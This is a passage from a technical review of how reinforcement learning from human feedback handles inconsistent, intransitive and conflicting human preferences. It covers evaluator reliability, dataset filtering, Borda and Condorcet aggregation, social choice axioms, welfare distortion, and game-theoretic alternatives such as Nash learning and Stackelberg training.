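This measure also differs from asking someone the same question twice. If a theme contains a mild prompt and a severe one, someone who rates them 20 and 95 may be drawing a sensible distinction, but looks less consistent than someone who rates them 90 and 95. Dividing by the person's overall variance only partly corrects for this. A strict evaluator who scores nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 will tend to look consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of evaluators matters, but the remaining evaluators were not necessarily right.

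Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections:

- **Better noise models could handle the problem.** They agree that a model could include a reliability parameter for each person and item, but argue that different causes need different remedies. Developers should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but fix the question if people misunderstand it.
- **Errors average out over many judgements.** They reply that some errors depend on wording or lean towards leniency, so averaging may not remove them.
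- **People were not paying attention.** They report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. Age, education, politics and other traits also predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it.
- **Checking costs too much.** They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.
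- **Human feedback is becoming less important.** They accept that this may happen, but point out that safety training and personalisation still depend on it.
- **The problem may be rare or harmless in practice.** They accept that its prevalence and its effect on trained models are open questions.

The reply to the objection about cost is convincing when the aim is to find very unreliable evaluators. The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 repeats, the estimate for an evaluator who agrees with themselves 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to separate good evaluators from average ones. The last objection is the most serious, because nobody has yet shown that filtering evaluators by these measures produces a better reward model.

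### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Changing the format of a question can also change the answer. *Peering Through Preferences*, by Bansal and colleagues, found a 58% mismatch between single and paired judgements. Some of this disagreement would probably have occurred even if people had used the same format twice, so researchers would need to measure that amount and subtract it to find the effect of the format alone.

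Psychologists have found both random and systematic causes of a similar mismatch with lotteries. People often choose a lottery with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot with a big prize, but then put a higher price on the long shot. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference reversals*, found that people took longer over choices that conflicted with their prices. The researchers attribute the mismatch to noisy judgements combined with a tendency to overprice long shots. If the mismatch between chatbot ratings and comparisons is also partly systematic, collecting more ratings will not make the two agree.

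### Cycles in language models' judgements

Developers often replace human evaluators with language models, which produce cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare responses from three chatbots at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a response's position tends to affect the models' judgements. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 20.9% to 22.9%, only slightly below the 25% that independent coin flips would produce. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no cycles among the chatbots.

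Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *ELSPR*, including 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they count the share of responses that belong to any cycle. When a judge compares many responses to the same question, a few contradictory choices can put most of the responses in a cycle. Yu and colleagues removed the comparisons that caused cycles, about a fifth of their data, and trained a new judge on the rest. The share of responses in cycles fell from 64% to 51%, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

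### How dataset builders filter preferences

Builders of large datasets seldom ask the same person to judge the same pair twice, and usually check each label against other labels and models instead. In one of the largest efforts, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

They began with a small set of pairs and built it up to about a million over eight rounds of the following steps:

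1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but remained responsible for the final judgement.
2. The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the labels that people had checked.
3. A program looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. It retrieved up to eight for each wrong prediction, and fewer for a correct one as the model's confidence rose.
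4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar pairs that people had checked as examples.

The team then filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work. If the best reward model's output matched a pair's existing label, they kept the pair without labelling it again. If it didn't, they used language models to decide. The team also trained a second reward model only on labels that people had checked, and removed labels that didn't match its output.

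Careful human checking improved the reward model most. In a test on the first round, the starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Filtering by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4. Giving them guidelines for each pair raised it by 1.1, and the full protocol raised it by 3.2. Filtering by language models without human examples raised it by only 0.1. The benefit of guidelines and tools suggests that many bad labels come from unclear criteria or unchecked facts, which developers can fix.

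In an experimental version, the team also added discarded pairs back to the training data with their labels reversed. This raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels would not have helped if they had been random, so many of them were probably consistently wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

However, this filtering does not show whether an evaluator would give the same answer again. It removes labels that conflict with the reward models, including those from people with a stable but unusual preference. It also keeps errors that the models and most evaluators share.

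### Which errors average out

Suppose an evaluator accidentally reverses 20% of their answers, regardless of which response is better. If they would otherwise choose A 90% of the time, they now choose it 74% of the time. Errors like this narrow the gap between two responses' learned scores, but with enough data they don't change which score is higher. Since RLHF datasets rarely repeat a pair, the errors have to average out across similar pairs.

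If people judge some subjects less consistently than others, the narrower gap leads the reward model to undervalue those subjects, as also happens when β varies between comparisons. Collecting more answers of the same kind will not correct this.

Non-attitudes are mostly harmless if people pick at random, because the reward model learns to give both responses similar scores. But people with no opinion may rely on an easy cue, such as length. If they always choose the longer response, the reward model learns to favour longer responses too.

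The wording of the instructions affects judgements in a similar way to the order of the two responses. If all evaluators receive the same instructions, any effect of the wording is present in every label. Developers can vary the wording at random, as they do the order, which partly cancels its effects and lets them measure how large those effects are. They still have to decide which wordings describe the judgement they want evaluators to make.

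If an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single score per option can reproduce those preferences, however much data is collected. Such a cycle can come from a fixed rule, like the one Tversky described, or from rankings that change with circumstances. Adding the relevant circumstances to the reward model's input can resolve cycles of the second kind, but a fixed rule that produces cycles needs a preference model that allows them. Majority voting can also create cycles when no individual voter's preferences contain one.

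Repeating questions is the easiest of these checks to run, but it detects only unstable answers. An evaluator who always picks the longer response would pass it.

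## Pooling many evaluators into one score

Evaluators who are perfectly consistent can still disagree because they want different things. A standard reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it treats this disagreement as noise around one shared score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes the evaluator's identity and the instructions they followed, which differ when a dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness.

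### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned scores rank options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often a random voter prefers it to a random alternative. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each option's score can be set independently. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists.

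Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Most evaluators prefer A to B, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of evaluators choose A over B.

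Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Because predicted and actual wins match at the best fit,

Borda score of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z

The right-hand side grows with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. The result also holds if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from a language model, but responses that the model produces more often then carry more weight in the score.

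The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses evaluators see. Without C, A would come first. If C stays and the language model also produces three rewordings of A that evaluators like equally, each version of A has a Borda score of 0.54, B has 0.52, and A is ahead again. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but developers have to decide how to measure similarity.

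Evaluators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and their favourite wins.

### Popularity and average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Suppose these students make up 80% of the group and each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 20. Including it raises average utility by 3.2, but responses that include it win only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

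If the low-income students gained only 2, everyone would make the same choices, but including the information would lower average utility by 0.4. Comparisons cannot distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average utility. The fitted order matches the order by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. This is plausible for random noise, but not for a subject that matters a great deal to one group.

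Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in evaluators' rankings. A response that someone desperately needs therefore counts little more than one they mildly prefer to everything else. This hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response to show where evaluators disagree.

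### Majorities that form a cycle

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of a Condorcet cycle. A third of evaluators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are therefore intransitive even though each evaluator's ranking is transitive.

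These rates match those of the professor whose ranking changed with the day of the week, so the Bradley-Terry model again gives all three options the same score.

Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, with three evaluators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses matters little if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

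### Axioms that the fitted scores fail

Social choice theorists study how groups combine individual preferences. They judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. The table shows four axioms that researchers have applied to reward models.

| Axiom | Requirement | Bradley-Terry with free scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If everyone prefers A to B, A scores higher | Satisfies |
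| Majority consistency | If most people rank A first, A scores highest | Fails |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner scores highest | Fails |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If one ranking matches the majority on every pair, the scores follow it | Fails |

In the example of 60% and 40%, the fitted ranking violates the last three, because the majority ranks the options A, B, C and the fitted ranking is B, A, C. Whether this is a fault is debatable. Some people would choose B because it is a compromise that nobody ranks last, but Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism of Borda, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

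A failure of Pareto optimality is harder to defend. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that it can happen when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses. It holds even if the developer has every evaluator's complete ranking and each evaluator's own preferences are linear.

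*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that has a single evaluator. Suppose the evaluator scores a response by its politeness plus a tenth of its detail. Compared with B, response A has 1 more unit of detail, while C has 0.05 more politeness and 0.05 less detail, so the evaluator ranks them A, C, B. The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, which limits their size. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which has much more detail than B or C, so the best fit gives detail a weight of almost 1 and politeness a weight of about 0.02. C then scores below B, although the only evaluator prefers C.

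Disagreement between evaluators can also keep the weights small, without an explicit limit on them. When evaluators disagree about which of two responses is better, a large difference between the responses' scores makes some of the recorded choices very improbable, which increases the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. Under further assumptions, they show that it holds for linear rewards when the feature differences between compared options are equal in size and spread evenly over all directions. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even in that case. The proofs show that these failures are possible but do not establish that they are common. Large groups rarely agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters"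 are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, tried to reduce violations of the axioms. Their method lets each response's score depart from the linear formula so that the axioms hold, and keeps these departures small. It also penalises the linear part for each pair that it ranks wrongly, because only the linear part can score new responses. On a real dataset with labels from individual evaluators, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry reward.

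### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well despite failing these axioms because developers usually pay only one evaluator to judge each pair. Every recorded preference rate is then either 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it won. They prove that when every pair has exactly one label, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. If the labels all agree with a single ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

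This guarantee applies to the recorded choices, which may not match the majority's. Suppose a different random evaluator judges each pair in the example of 60% and 40%. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both 40% of the time, and otherwise the choices form a cycle. The Condorcet winner, A, is therefore less likely to come first than B. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts also tends to average these single votes, which produces the Borda count again. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that evaluators largely agree on many of the tasks where developers have used it.

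Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with the majority's choice before fitting. If each option's score can vary freely, the fitted model then ranks options by how many pairs they win by majority, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins two pairs, B wins one and C wins none. If every evaluator ranks all the options, this method satisfies all four axioms.

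Ge and colleagues found that, with linear rewards, the same change ensures pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They designed a rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, and each position goes to the option with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. They present the rule as a theoretical result and did not test whether it improves on standard RLHF.

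Majority labels also discard the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. The information about Pell Grants would still be ranked lower, however much the minority needed it.

### Finding hidden groups

Developers could treat groups differently if they knew which groups existed, but pairwise choices may not reveal them. Evaluators split evenly on every pair in both populations below.

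| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the evaluators | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Other half | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| Share preferring A to B, B to C, or A to C | 50% each | 50% each |
| Favourite of the three | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |

B is nobody's favourite in the first population but half the evaluators' favourite in the second. No amount of unlinked pairwise data would show this difference, but asking evaluators to pick the best of the three or rank them all would.

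Linking two comparisons to the same person also distinguishes the two populations. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of evaluators under mild conditions. Raheja and Pochhi's claim that rankings of three or more responses are necessary is therefore too strong. The rankings by InstructGPT's contractors linked comparisons to the same person, but fitting one score to the resulting pairs does not use those links.

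Knowing the groups would also let developers pursue goals other than maximizing average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness would choose the first. With only one comparison per person, developers can't tell whether people are indifferent between two responses or strongly divided over them.

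### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this missing information can cost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each evaluator follows their own Bradley-Terry model with rationality parameter β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

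(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options, even with unlimited evaluators. For RLHF without a KL constraint, which picks the Borda winner, they prove that distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response. The other 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other response. The minority nearly always choose A, but their choices cannot show how much more they care. The majority's slight preference against A is therefore enough to balance them. Every pair splits almost evenly, so A looks no better than the others, although its average utility is 0.2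 and theirs is 0.08.

Asking each person for more comparisons does not remove this limit for Borda and many other standard voting rules, because they ignore which answers came from the same person.

A KL constraint can make the loss far larger. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from response B and 0 from A and C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. If almost all comparisons involve C, the reward model's scores for A and B depend on how often each beats C. B wins 0.025% of the time and A wins 0.022%, so B gets the higher score. If the original language model almost never produces C and the constraint keeps it rare, training can only favour A or B. It favours B, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high.

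Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same problem, while Nash learning, which uses no score, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the constraint. Their exponential example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the original model produces, and they do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses match the model's. All these figures are worst cases, so they do not measure how much welfare real systems lose.

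### Sharing responses in proportion

Another option is to give up on a single winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose producing each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data do not reveal these shares, but they do limit them. Anyone who ranks a response first would choose it in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot exceed its lowest win rate,

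u(y) = lowest P(y ≻ z) over the alternatives z

The policy then gives each response y a probability equal to its limit u(y) divided by the sum of the limits for all responses. In the example of 60% and 40%, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy reproduces the true shares. In the two populations that split evenly on every pair, every limit is 0.5, so each response gets a probability of one third.

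A response's probability is always at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits. The method also restricts manipulation, since a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences. But no method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose a Condorcet winner, because always choosing the Condorcet winner would mean producing A every time. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the response with the highest limit.

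A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and 100,000 sampled comparisons. It measured proportionality as the lowest ratio, across the films, of a film's probability to its share of first choices, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |

The proportional method improved representation but had a lower win rate than DPO. In a language model trained on invented preferences about colours, its win rate was 62%, against 86% for DPO, and proportionality rose only from 0 to 0.09. With more realistic prompts, for which GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the two methods were much closer. Proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when groups preferred different styles, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise.

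Proportional shares make sense for matters of taste, but less so for questions with a correct answer, where a wrong answer that many evaluators prefer would get a share too. Proportional shares also don't match responses to the people who want them. The college chatbot would mention Pell Grants in a fifth of its answers, whether or not the student asking had a low income.

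## Preference models without a single score

Suppose that evaluators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit is the same as for the earlier cycles, with equal scores and a prediction of 50% for every pair. Evaluators with no preferences would produce the same scores. The average loss would stay at 0.69 even with more data, while a model that predicted the true rates would reach 0.61.

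Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that if one pair is left out, the top score is arbitrary because it depends on which comparisons the developer collected. A wins if A and C are not compared, B wins if A and B are not compared, and C wins if B and C are not compared.

Few real preferences are purely cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the log-odds of each choice into a part that scores can produce and a cyclic part. In the earlier example, A beat B and B beat C 75% of the time, but A beat C only 60% of the time. The scores contribute 0.5 to the log-odds between neighbours, and the cycle contributes 0.6 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. A still beats C because its score lead of 1.0 is larger than the 0.6 the cycle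 subtracts. As Singh and Davidov (2026) note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, a poor fit is therefore a sign of a cyclic part but not proof that the preferences themselves form a cycle.

### Predicting each pair directly

The simplest alternative is a pair preference model, a network that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that an evaluator prefers the first. For example, a developer can show a language model a text and two summaries, ask which summary is better, and use the probability it assigns to the answer "1". Such a model can predict a 70% preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A.

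*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of models that read two responses together and predict which is preferred. The prediction can change when the responses swap places, even if the developer shuffled their order during training. The model also has to read every pair, so comparing 64 responses takes 2,016 runs, whereas a reward model needs 64.

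Their general preference model reads each response once and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers. In the smallest version, each response has two numbers. If A has the embedding (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the difference, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Mathematicians call this property skew symmetry. These embeddings reproduce the cycle:

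| Response | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| C | −0.49 | −0.86 |

For A against B, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49) = 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 70%. The other two pairs give the same result. If the three embeddings are drawn as arrows from the centre of a circle, they are a third of a turn apart. Each response beats any other whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own.

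The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has the same second number. If that number is 1, the formula reduces to σ(a₁ − b₁). With longer embeddings, the model adds up several such products, one for each pair of numbers, and another part of the network weights each product according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response are enough to reproduce any preferences among k responses, as long as no preference is completely certain.

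Short embeddings have a blind spot. Suppose that a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C. With two numbers per response, D's arrow would need all three others within half a turn anticlockwise of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four numbers can solve this case, but that for any fixed length some larger cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

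P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part)

If the cyclic part never exceeds 1 and D's score is 2 higher than each of the others', D beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues built artificial preference cycles from a dataset's ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50–63%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9% when both used a 2-billion-parameter language model, but the gap was only 91.9% to 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench has one better and one worse response per prompt, so it cannot contain cycles, and the improvement must come from something other than modelling them. Longer embeddings may make the network easier to fit.

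Huang and colleagues used the harder RewardBench 2. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the Bradley-Terry model scored 70.10%, the best general preference model 70.08% and their hybrid 70.95%. They emphasise the hybrid's lead on prompts with several equally good answers, 74.51% against 73.53%. Those percentages fit a test of 102 items, and if that was the test's size, the hybrid got only one more item right.

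### The policy that no other policy beats

Without a score, developers need another definition of a good policy. One option is to let policies compete. If π and π′ each answer the same prompt, P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an evaluator prefers π's answer, averaged over the answers that each might give. The goal is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

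In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. Suppose instead that the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent that always answers A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.3c. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this is 0.5 + 0.2(b − c), so the opponent wins at most half the time only if b is no larger than c. Similarly, an opponent that always answers B wins at most half the time only if c is no larger than a, and one that always answers C only if a is no larger than b. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one third.

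This solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists for any set of preference rates. If one response beats all others, the equilibrium is to give it every time. In the earlier example of 60% and 40%, the equilibrium is A, not the Borda winner B.

An uneven cycle has a less intuitive solution. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time.

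| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 65% | 40% | 45% |
| Share under the highest Bradley-Terry score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share in the Nash equilibrium | 29% | 14% | 57% |

Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because it is the only response that beats A, even though A does much better on average. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) question whether such a pessimistic goal suits language models. It protects against an adversary who knows the policy and picks the best counter to it, but a chatbot's users are not such adversaries.

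### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues brought this objective to language models in 2023. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. Train a pair preference model on evaluators' choices.
2. Define a game between two policies, π and π′, with a KL penalty on each for moving away from the original model π₀. The first player maximises and the second minimises P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π₀).
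3. Approach the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, the algorithm blends the current policy with the original one and trains the policy to beat this blend without moving far from it.

Because of the penalty on the opponent, the policy doesn't have to perform well against strange responses that the original model would almost never write. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) extends the same game to risk-sensitive players.

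Both players face the same game, so a single policy can play against itself. Gokul Swamy and colleagues used this idea in self-play preference optimisation (SPO) in 2024. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the winning responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy. Because the reward depends on the other responses the policy produces, it changes as the policy does, unlike a fixed score.

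The similarly named SPPO, which came out the same year, aims for the update

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose that a policy in the 70% cycle starts with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% for A, B and C. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 45% and C 55%. With η = 10, the new probabilities are 47%, 14% and 39%. C has gained because A was common. Once C is common B will gain, and then A, so the policy chases itself around the cycle. Its average over many rounds approaches one third each, but the latest version may not.

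This matters because a developer wants to release one model, not an average of hundreds. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly different algorithms shrink the duality gap. This gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds 50%, so it is 0.4 for a policy that always answers A in the 70% cycle. Ignoring constants, SPPO needs on the order of 1/δ² rounds to reduce the gap of its average policy to δ, or about 10,000 rounds for δ = 0.01. A later algorithm, EGPO, needs about 1/δ rounds, or 100, and its guarantee covers the final policy.

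Chen and colleagues prove that with a third algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, the error of the latest policy eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. The 70% cycle has such an equilibrium, but there is none when one response beats all the others. Language models can also always produce responses that nobody would choose, and an equilibrium would give those no probability.

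### The IPO loss

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a simpler objective in 2023, called IPO. The policy competes with a fixed opponent μ instead of one that adapts:

maximise P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ). This is the solution behind DPO with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against μ. To train towards it from recorded comparisons, let h be the difference between two log-ratios,

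h = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

where y⁺ and y⁻ are again the chosen and rejected responses. The IPO loss is (h − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1, each comparison pulls h towards 5 in favour of its winner. If evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time, the two pulls balance at 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7. DPO behaves very differently when evaluators nearly agree:

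| Share choosing A over B | h under IPO | h under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46 |
| 100% | 5.0 | No limit |

In DPO, a response that wins every comparison has no finite best score, so the KL penalty can have no effect. IPO avoids this problem because it uses the win rate itself, which never exceeds 100%.

But IPO does not preserve cycles, because it scores each response by a single number, its win rate against a fixed opponent. If the opponent in the 70% cycle picks uniformly, every response wins half the time and training does not change the policy. If the opponent always answers A, training favours C. Later methods such as online IPO and INPO keep IPO's squared loss but generate new comparisons from the current policy, which turns the problem back into a game.

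### Choosing an equilibrium after training

Developers can also compute an equilibrium without training the policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N responses to a prompt, compare every pair with a preference model, solve the resulting game and draw the answer from the game's equilibrium. The usual alternative, best-of-N, picks the response with the highest reward.

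The comparison used a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pair preference model, both trained from the same 4-billion-parameter language model on the same human choices. A language model judged the selected responses against answers that people had preferred. With 128 responses per prompt, Nash selection won 68.0% of the time, best-of-N won 64.0%, and a random response won 47.0%. The tests used 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and the 4-point difference between Nash selection and best-of-N could be chance.

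Another experiment, with a different preference model, suggests that the equilibrium itself adds little. Hosseini and colleagues compared Nash selection with picking the response with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate over the other candidates. Both rules used the same pairwise predictions.

| Dataset | Random response | Highest average win rate | Nash selection |
|---|---|---|---|
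| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

In 73.8% of the samples, one response beat all 63 others, so the two rules made the same choice. In the remaining samples, small errors in the preference model could have created cycles among 64 similar responses, even if human preferences contain none. Any real advantage over best-of-N may therefore come mostly from giving the preference model both responses at once.

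That advantage requires more computation. Comparing every pair of 128 responses takes 8,128 predictions, while best-of-N needs only 128. Nash selection is also more sensitive to how rarely the original model writes the needed responses. Its worst-case error grows in proportion to a measure of that rarity, whereas the error of the best score-based method grows with the square root of a similar measure.

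### Leaders, followers and several opponents

In the Stackelberg method of Pásztor and colleagues, the players take turns. A Leader answers the prompt, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to improve on it. In the 70% cycle, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The Leader chooses the answer most likely to win against the Follower's reply. In the uneven cycle, the Leader always answers A, which wins 40% of the time against the strongest reply, so it doesn't need to randomise.

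Taking turns helps a user who can ask for another answer. If the user's favourite in the 70% cycle is A, three independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include it 70% of the time. One answer from the Leader followed by two from the Follower covers the whole cycle, so A is always included.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters in this way and compared it with two other models, one trained by Nash learning and one trained on a score. The Leader tied with the Nash policy, and the Follower beat it 59.4% of the time. The Follower has the advantage of seeing a first draft, but prompting the Nash policy to improve its own answers did not help (49.3%), so training for the task mattered.

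The experiment provides less evidence about score-based training. The Follower beat the score-trained policy 65.6% of the time, but that policy had collapsed into repeating one apology for being unable to discuss politics. The cycles also came partly from the experiment's design, in which the preference model was a vote among five reward models for qualities such as correctness and brevity. Voting produced cycles among the sampled responses on 57% of prompts. The same preference model also judged the results.

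In a larger test using models with 8 billion parameters, the Follower had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.6% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.0% for the Leader and 33.4% for a DPO model from the same starting point. The order was reversed on a test of following precise instructions, where DPO scored 75.2%, the Leader 71.7% and the Follower 61.9%.

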